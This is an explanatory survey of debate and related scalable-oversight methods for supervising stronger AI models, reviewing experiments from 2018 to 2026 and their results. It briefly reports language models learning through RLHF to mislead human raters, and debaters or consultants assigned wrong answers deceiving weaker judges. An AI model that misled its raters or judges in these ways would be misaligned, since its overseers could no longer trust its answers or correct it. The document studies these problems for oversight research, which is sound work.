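# Debate and other scalable oversight methods tested with large language models

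## What debate is and how it is tested

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which of them is right. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways in which a weaker supervisor can accurately judge or train a stronger AI system. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a question and vote in order to improve an answer. That is a separate subject.)

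Such a method is needed because of how developers usually train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. When raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect by giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers on a reading test and a programming test. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading test and 18.3% on the programming test.

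### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising a model through a zero-sum game. Two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The model learns by playing against itself, as programs had already learned Go and chess, and each verdict trains it toward whatever wins. The players choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either one to lie. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate, since a model trained against a strong opponent should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

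All of this depends on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". An example from the paper shows how that could be true. Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total, and also the total for the lower half of the range. If her overall figure is false, her figure for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. They repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check is prime or not. By checking some sums and that one number, the judge catches an error in a count far too long to carry out.

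Most questions do not split into parts so neatly. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test, and worried that people might believe whatever fitted their existing opinions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked whether the claim holds beyond easily checked statements, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

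The proposal also included an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Without help, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can solve problems in the class P. The judge can also check proposed solutions to problems in NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. Real models do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms, so the result shows only that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what debate can supervise.

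The one experiment in the paper used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from a few visible pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time; with six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest debater had to commit to a false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters were not trained models but a search program with full access to the judge, which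 approximates very strong play. The experiment therefore supports the reasoning behind debate when all evidence is genuine, but does not show whether debate works with arguments in ordinary language.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Most experiments since then have instead prompted already trained models to argue and measured how often the judge is right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, pointed out that prompting only approximates debate, because the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing the field, similarly objected that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal was to train more accurate models. A judge's accuracy with today's debaters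 is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether thousands of rounds of training to win would make a model honest or just evasive. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, make the same distinction between their own training runs and earlier evaluations.

### How researchers test it

Scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check, but an experimenter needs a way to check the answers to score a test of it. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from an earlier, untried proposal. The experimenter picks a task at which a model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. The laypeople use the oversight method to try to get reliable answers from the model, without consulting the experts. At the end, the experimenter scores their answers using the experts' judgment or an answer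 key. If a method raises laypeople to expert level, that is some evidence that it would raise experts above their own level.

Bowman and colleagues tried this with a very simple method, a chat with an unreliable assistant. Half of their test used specialised exam questions, and the other half used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset on which much of the later work on debate relies. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021)
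collected its 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave one group of readers only 45 seconds with each text and labelled a question "hard" if most of that group got it wrong, which happened for about half the questions. The majority answer among readers with unlimited time was correct for 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The questions therefore have known answers that careful readers can usually find but hurried readers often miss.

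Bowman and colleagues' participants, given five minutes per question, scored 48.6% on QuALITY alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which scored 66.9% at best by itself. On the exam questions, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, which scored 65.6% by itself. The samples were small (four people per task, 100 questions per condition), and participants learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer could not do. Even so, people and the model together scored higher than either alone, which made sandwiching look workable.

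Sandwiching suits other oversight methods as well as debate, and three of them come up repeatedly in this literature:

- **Model-written critiques.** A model points out flaws in an answer and a person takes them into account. In the experiments of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people with this help found more flaws, including serious ones, in about the same time.
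- **Task decomposition.** A person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones that models can answer. Christiano and colleagues trained models this way in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of this scheme.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation.** Here nobody helps the supervisor. Developers train a strong model on a weaker one's imperfect labels and hope that it outdoes its teacher, the approach of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The later theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which this happens, and traces the limits largely to the quality of the weak teacher.

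To test debate, the experimenter has to make the debaters better informed or more able than the judge. One option is to let the debaters read a source document that the judge cannot see. This creates a clean gap, but only in knowledge, and Irving and colleagues describe it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The other option is to show everyone the same question and use a less capable judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. Using a less capable judge is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but the judge may already know the answer or hold a firm wrong opinion about it.

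Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, dealt with that difficulty by asking judges for their answers both before and after the debate. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments in front of judges with no expertise in them. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

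A score like 57.6% means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model. (Some papers call this the "naive" judge.) The highest score debate could be expected to reach is that of a judge with full information, who can read everything the debaters can. Consultancy falls between the two. One model argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. The experimenter normally assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions criticism from some researchers who think this makes consultancy a poor benchmark. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a stricter version, double consultancy, among its baselines. In double consultancy, two models argue for their answers independently and the judge reads both. If debate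 beats double consultancy, the gain must come from the exchange between the debaters, since the judge hears both sides either way.

### Tests before 2024

The first tests on QuALITY used human writers in place of models. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to support each argument with short excerpts from the text. Judges had 90 seconds with the passage. Some saw only the passage, others also saw the excerpts, and a third group saw the passage, excerpts and arguments. The excerpts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. One possible reason is that the two writers worked separately, so neither could respond to the other's argument.

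The same group therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and allowed judges up to five minutes. Under the ordinary incentives, judges with the passage and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the opening round and 72.2% after the rebuttals, a drop too small to be statistically significant. These judges could consult the passage and already did fairly well with it, so the arguments could help them less than they would help a judge who could see none of the text.

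In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) removed the judge's access to the text. They also recruited more skilled debaters. Of their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY and concerned science-fiction stories, whose content judges could hardly guess from general knowledge. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. A consultant got twice the space per turn, so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate.

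Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04). Guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers estimated that the maximum was about 92.5% because some questions had doubtful answers. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Based on the transcripts, this may be because GPT-4 debaters supplied only about a third as much new quotation per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for the humans. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants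 who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases.

Michael and colleagues read these figures as a trend. When skilled arguers replaced weak ones, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, which is the pattern one would want if debate is meant for ever stronger systems. Their analysis of the judges' mistakes supports this reading. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that more skilled debaters should make less often. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would presumably hide it better.

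However, the trend rests on comparing one model with one group of people, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones. The researchers also added the consultancy and GPT-4 conditions partway through collecting data, and they acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed strategies that would have misled the judge. A firmer test needed language models that could argue competently at several levels of skill. Khan and colleagues attempted such a test in 2024.

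## The case for debate: the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues

If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, then making both debaters more persuasive should help the honest one more and so make judges more accurate, even if the debaters are only trying to win. In consultancy, a more persuasive model should make judges less accurate, because nobody contradicts it when it defends a wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using language models whose persuasiveness they could vary. Both predictions held, and the paper became the main experimental argument for debate.

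### How the experiment worked

The questions came from QuALITY and concerned science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question paired the correct answer with the wrong answer that earlier human readers had found most tempting. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that most hurried readers had got wrong. The honest debater therefore always had a clear answer to defend, which would not be true of many questions people might want to ask an advanced AI system.

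Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Both were instructed to make an opening case, then criticise the opponent's, then reply to the criticism. Their instructions differed only in the answer they had to defend. Consultancy also lasted three rounds, with questions to the consultant between rounds.

Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so the researchers gave both protocols the same total of 900 words. Each of the two debaters could write 150 words per turn, and a consultant could write 300. Model judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers had the models judge every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

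Debaters could quote from the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, but with the first prompts the researchers tried, model judges believed unverified quotations as much as verified ones.

The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. All five date from 2023 and have long been superseded. The main results use GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the five, as debater and consultant. Every model except Claude 1.3 also served as a judge, so a judge could be as capable as the debaters and differ only in not having the story.

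For the human study, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a data-labelling platform and trained them for a week on easier questions. They kept 21, based on how closely each person's verdicts agreed with the group's and how well each person explained their verdicts. They did not select people for accuracy on the hard questions, because a real overseer would have no answer key. The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. Judges did not find out during the test whether they had been right.

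### Accuracy with and without debate

| What the judge had to go on | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (direct answering) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | not measured |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model judges knew nothing useful about the stories by themselves. One way to express the benefit of a method is the share it closes of the gap between direct answering and full access to the text:

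(accuracy with the method − accuracy of direct answering) ÷ (accuracy with the full text − accuracy of direct answering)

For model judges, debate closes (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 62% of the gap, and consultancy closes about 13%. These figures come from the 47 questions in the human test, so each question accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy. On a set of 400 questions, debate still beat consultancy with every model judge, and Khan and colleagues report that it closed 60% of the gap.

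The ceiling for human judges is uncertain. Unhurried readers in the original QuALITY study scored 89% on hard questions, but the ceiling here should be higher because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all such readers had answered correctly. If it lies between 89% and 100%, debate closed 70% to 97% of the gap and consultancy closed 45% to 62%. These ranges are rough because the 60% for direct answering comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Debate's lead over consultancy is better supported, since it was statistically significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048).

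A few months earlier, Michael and colleagues had found no such lead when GPT-4 did the arguing. The new result does not seem to depend on one particular setup. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller trials with human judges, using different GPT-4 versions, prompts and argument lengths. Across the trials and the final test, accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy whenever a trial included both. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the experiment on 40 questions with a GPT-4-Turbo judge and debaters not optimised for persuasiveness. The judge's accuracy rose from 40% with no help to 82.5% with debate, close to the 85% it scored when it could read the story.

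The human judges' mistakes followed the pattern that Michael and colleagues had found, which again suggests that more skilled models would help debate and harm consultancy. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. When a consultant offers no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

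### Confidence, questions and quotations

Judges also stated how confident they were in each verdict. The human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better in debate than in consultancy, and in debate they tended to be underconfident. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and check the others another way. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy in debates without judge questions rose from 88% to 94%. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Model judges were consistently overconfident, so their stated confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy.

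Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read the finished debate. Model judges did worse when a model put questions to the debaters. Khan and colleagues found the human result surprising, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The result suggests that debate could take fairly little human time, because the models can finish a debate before a person looks at it.

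A further test with model judges, which varied the number of rounds, makes it less clear why debate worked. The judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate after that. A one-round debate contains no rebuttals, because both debaters write at the same time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing a case for each answer, and little from the rebuttals. A double consultancy, in which two models argue independently, would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

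In the other test, judges saw only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. They were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people, who benefited from excerpts but gained nothing more from the arguments. Of the 16 human judges in the new study who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

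Judges seem to have benefited mainly from genuine evidence that two opposing debaters had picked out for them. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits worked the same way, since its debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. Having rivals find the relevant evidence helps a judge who cannot read the source, but the result is weaker evidence about how debate works on questions for which there is nothing reliable to quote.

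### The effect of more persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often a judge picks its side, averaged over debates in which it defends each of the two answers. This measure requires no answer key, so a developer could use it to improve debaters on questions to which nobody knows the answer, provided that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts.

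The researchers made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N sampling. At each turn the debater wrote N versions of its argument, with N as high as 32. A second model, which like the judge had not seen the story, read each version next to a placeholder reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it was to side with the debater. The debater then used the version with the highest score. For some debaters the researchers also added a critic that had read the story and suggested improvements, which the debater used to rewrite its argument. This helped less than best-of-N.

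By combining these techniques with four of the models, they created 20 debaters of varying skill and entered them in a tournament on 291 questions. As in a Swiss chess tournament, each debater met opponents of similar standing. Every pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, so that nobody gained from being given the easier answer. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

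win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For a debater with a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so the win rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.56), or 64%, compared with 50% for debaters with equal ratings.

Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to calculate two more ratings for each debater, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. To see how this affected judges' accuracy, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judges were right more often when the debaters had higher ratings.

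With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as best-of-N made them more persuasive. Consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so choosing among many drafts mostly improved their deceptive arguments. The same techniques, applied to the same kinds of model, therefore helped the judge only when there was an opponent, which is the strongest evidence in the paper for the original idea behind debate.

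GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the gain in accuracy might have come only from arguments that suited that particular model. However, the trend also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. Stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill. When the researchers used a different model to select the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge rose less with N, so some of the gain does depend on the same model selecting and judging.

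There is much less evidence that persuasive debaters help *human* judges. In a separate trial with 32 questions, people judged two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. As the theory predicts, the judges were less accurate than with the best GPT-4-Turbo debater, rated 141. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though their ratings differed by 139 points. The ratings came from model judges, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them.

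Best-of-N is also a limited way to optimise a debater. It picks the most convincing of the arguments a model already produces, and for GPT-4-Turbo the gains levelled off after 16 samples. Reinforcement learning could lead a model to use strategies it would otherwise almost never use, and some of these might work by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

### Limits the researchers acknowledged

In this experiment, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. Future systems may also reason better than their supervisors, and Khan and colleagues say their results do not cover this case. In side tests where no text was hidden from the judge, they found little or no benefit from debate.

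Khan and colleagues also stress that debate depends heavily on verified quotations. Without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful forms of debate to rest on other checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics. It is an open question whether debate would still work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one short story. A strong model may also give correct answers that it cannot support with any source.

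Another limit is that RLHF had given all the debaters some tendency towards honesty, so a model assigned the wrong answer would sometimes concede. Concessions make a protocol look better than it is, because they leave the judge with an easy choice. The researchers tried to prevent them by using tempting wrong answers, adjusting the prompts, and improving the debaters' win rates instead of the judge's accuracy. A model that had learned to deceive might still be a much more dangerous opponent, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with one.

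### Origins and reception

The paper appeared in February 2024. Akbir Khan of University College London led the project, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic was the senior author. John Hughes and Dan Valentine, who share lead authorship with Khan, received funding for part of the work from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS lists the paper among the results of its Summer 2023 cohort, in which Perez mentored Hughes. (A profile on the programme's website, MATS's *David Abecassis*, credits the Summer 2024 cohort with contributions to it, but that cohort began in June 2024, four months after the paper came out.)

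Perez still mentors at MATS. The current description of his group, MATS's *Anthropic*, mentions debate as past work and lists scalable oversight as a research area. Two other mentors, both at Google DeepMind, have proposed new work on debate. Samuel Albanie offered projects testing debate and similar protocols on leading models (MATS's *AI Oversight + Control*), and Mary Phuong's past project ideas include a study of debate between two untrusted models (MATS's *Mary Phuong*).

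In July 2024 Khan and colleagues presented the paper in an oral session at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, where it won a Best Paper award. By then some AI safety researchers had complained that it claimed too much. One liked the work but thought the abstract should have said that the results came from a single dataset and from debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. Another objected that "leads to" in the title makes a finding from one set of experiments sound like a general rule, and worried that people working on AI policy might conclude that more persuasive AI is generally good.

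Khan and colleagues accepted the point about the abstract, agreed that QuALITY is a narrow test, and said they would add caveats. The abstract in the conference proceedings still says without qualification that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". A later version keeps the title but limits that claim to QuALITY and adds that the judges were "otherwise as capable" as the debaters.

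## The case that debate helps only under certain conditions

The added caveats also lead to a more sceptical view, that debate worked in 2024 because it gave the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise see. A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the evidence but lack the skill to assess it. Debate might then add little, or help only some judges.

### Tests with nothing hidden from the judge

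In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with other methods on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, debaters and judges saw the same text. In the ninth, the questions were about images that both could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, all long superseded.

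Debate beat consultancy on every task. Whether it beat direct answering depended on the type of task. With hidden text, debate made every judge more accurate except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Even so, all four judges did better still when they could simply read the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering |
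|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Khan and colleagues also used the same model as judge and debater in their side tests without hidden text, where they found little or no benefit. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. The two middle rows, where the judge was weaker than the debaters, show a small benefit or none.

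Persuasiveness also had a weaker effect than in the earlier experiment. All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with more persuasive debaters when there was hidden text, but persuasiveness made little difference otherwise. Picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

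These results may underestimate debate. Developers train and select models largely to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, so Kenton and colleagues suspect that a little training in judging would help. They also prompted their debaters without training them. Training might teach debaters to use rebuttals better, which had no significant effect in these tests.

### A stronger baseline than consultancy

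Debate's consistent lead over consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it completely will be right 50% of the time, however capable the consultant is. Kenton and colleagues use this set-up to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but they acknowledge that it is probably a weak baseline. In normal use, a model would usually argue for the answer it rates as most likely to be right.

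In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues tried it, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. A judge who always agreed with the model would get the same scores. They also introduced a matching form of debate, open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it.

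Judges were no more accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy. On the tasks with hidden text, they were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

However, in open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer correct answers but caught many more wrong ones. Open consultancy can still have a high average score because the model is usually right, even though it does almost nothing when the model is wrong, which is when oversight matters. If developers trained a model on these verdicts, they would reward its mistakes along with its correct answers.

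People too have trouble doing better than they would by copying a model's answers. In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read one model-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

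Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants were most accurate when they sent the assistant no messages, and less accurate the longer they talked to it. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people answering what they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy can beat both the person and the model, but it offers no protection once the model knows more than the person about everything. (Recchia has since worked on debate itself, as a co-author of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).)

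### When criticism helps a judge who can see everything

A fairer test of debate would hide nothing from the judge, use open consultancy as the baseline and include recent models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran such a test in May 2026 (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

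The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts). Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100.

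Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. In the third pairing, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the gain was 14.0 points with the main judge instructions and 7.3 with simpler ones. The other two pairings, a smaller Qwen pair and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, showed no significant change. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected almost no additional correct ones.

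These results rule out the strongest version of the sceptical view. The judges had all the evidence, and debate still helped some of them. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold:

- **The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.** Otherwise it has nothing to teach the judge. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.
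- **The judge must check the criticism instead of taking it on trust.** In the three successful pairings, judges nearly always did some checking of their own. In the other two they checked less once a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic and 16% to 31% with one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the whole pattern.

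Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and one critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw a full debate. A developer who only wants more accurate verdicts could therefore skip the rebuttals. Training may be different, because when Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model in 2026, an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

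### The June update

In June the researchers added three sets of mathematics problems and reported the results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Debate now beat open consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score (out of 100) for four amounts of information.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
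|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
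| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In mathematics, debate's measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline. For gpt-oss, debate scored 6.4 points more than open consultancy but slightly less than showing the judge the solution with no arguments. Debate looked helpful there because the consultant's one-sided explanations had made the judge perform worse. For the larger Qwen pair, debate scored 15.5 points more than open consultancy but only 4.9 more than showing the solution alone. In the three combinations with the largest gains on logic and programming, debate scored well above both baselines.

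The update also casts doubt on how much checking the judges did. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgement, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their second condition. It also matters for safety, because a judge that follows the critic is only as reliable as the critic. The critics could choose which side to take, so the experiments do not show what would happen if a critic tried to mislead the judge.

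One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this protocol was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives higher scores to judges with a balanced mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and responded to the second by publishing plain accuracy figures. Accuracy was also higher with debate in the five successful combinations, by about 11 percentage points for both logic pairings, 7.6 for programming, and 2.5 and 5.0 for mathematics.

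### Human and model judges

Results from models may not carry over to people. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change (p = .028). In a separate group, consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The study had 507 human participants, but they were split across five conditions. The debate percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after.

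The debate group started with lower accuracy than the other group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. It had more room to improve, and some people would have moved to the right answer just by guessing again, so the 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. Two other groups provide a check because they also read debates, then discussed them with other judges. Before the discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but both suggest a real, smaller benefit.

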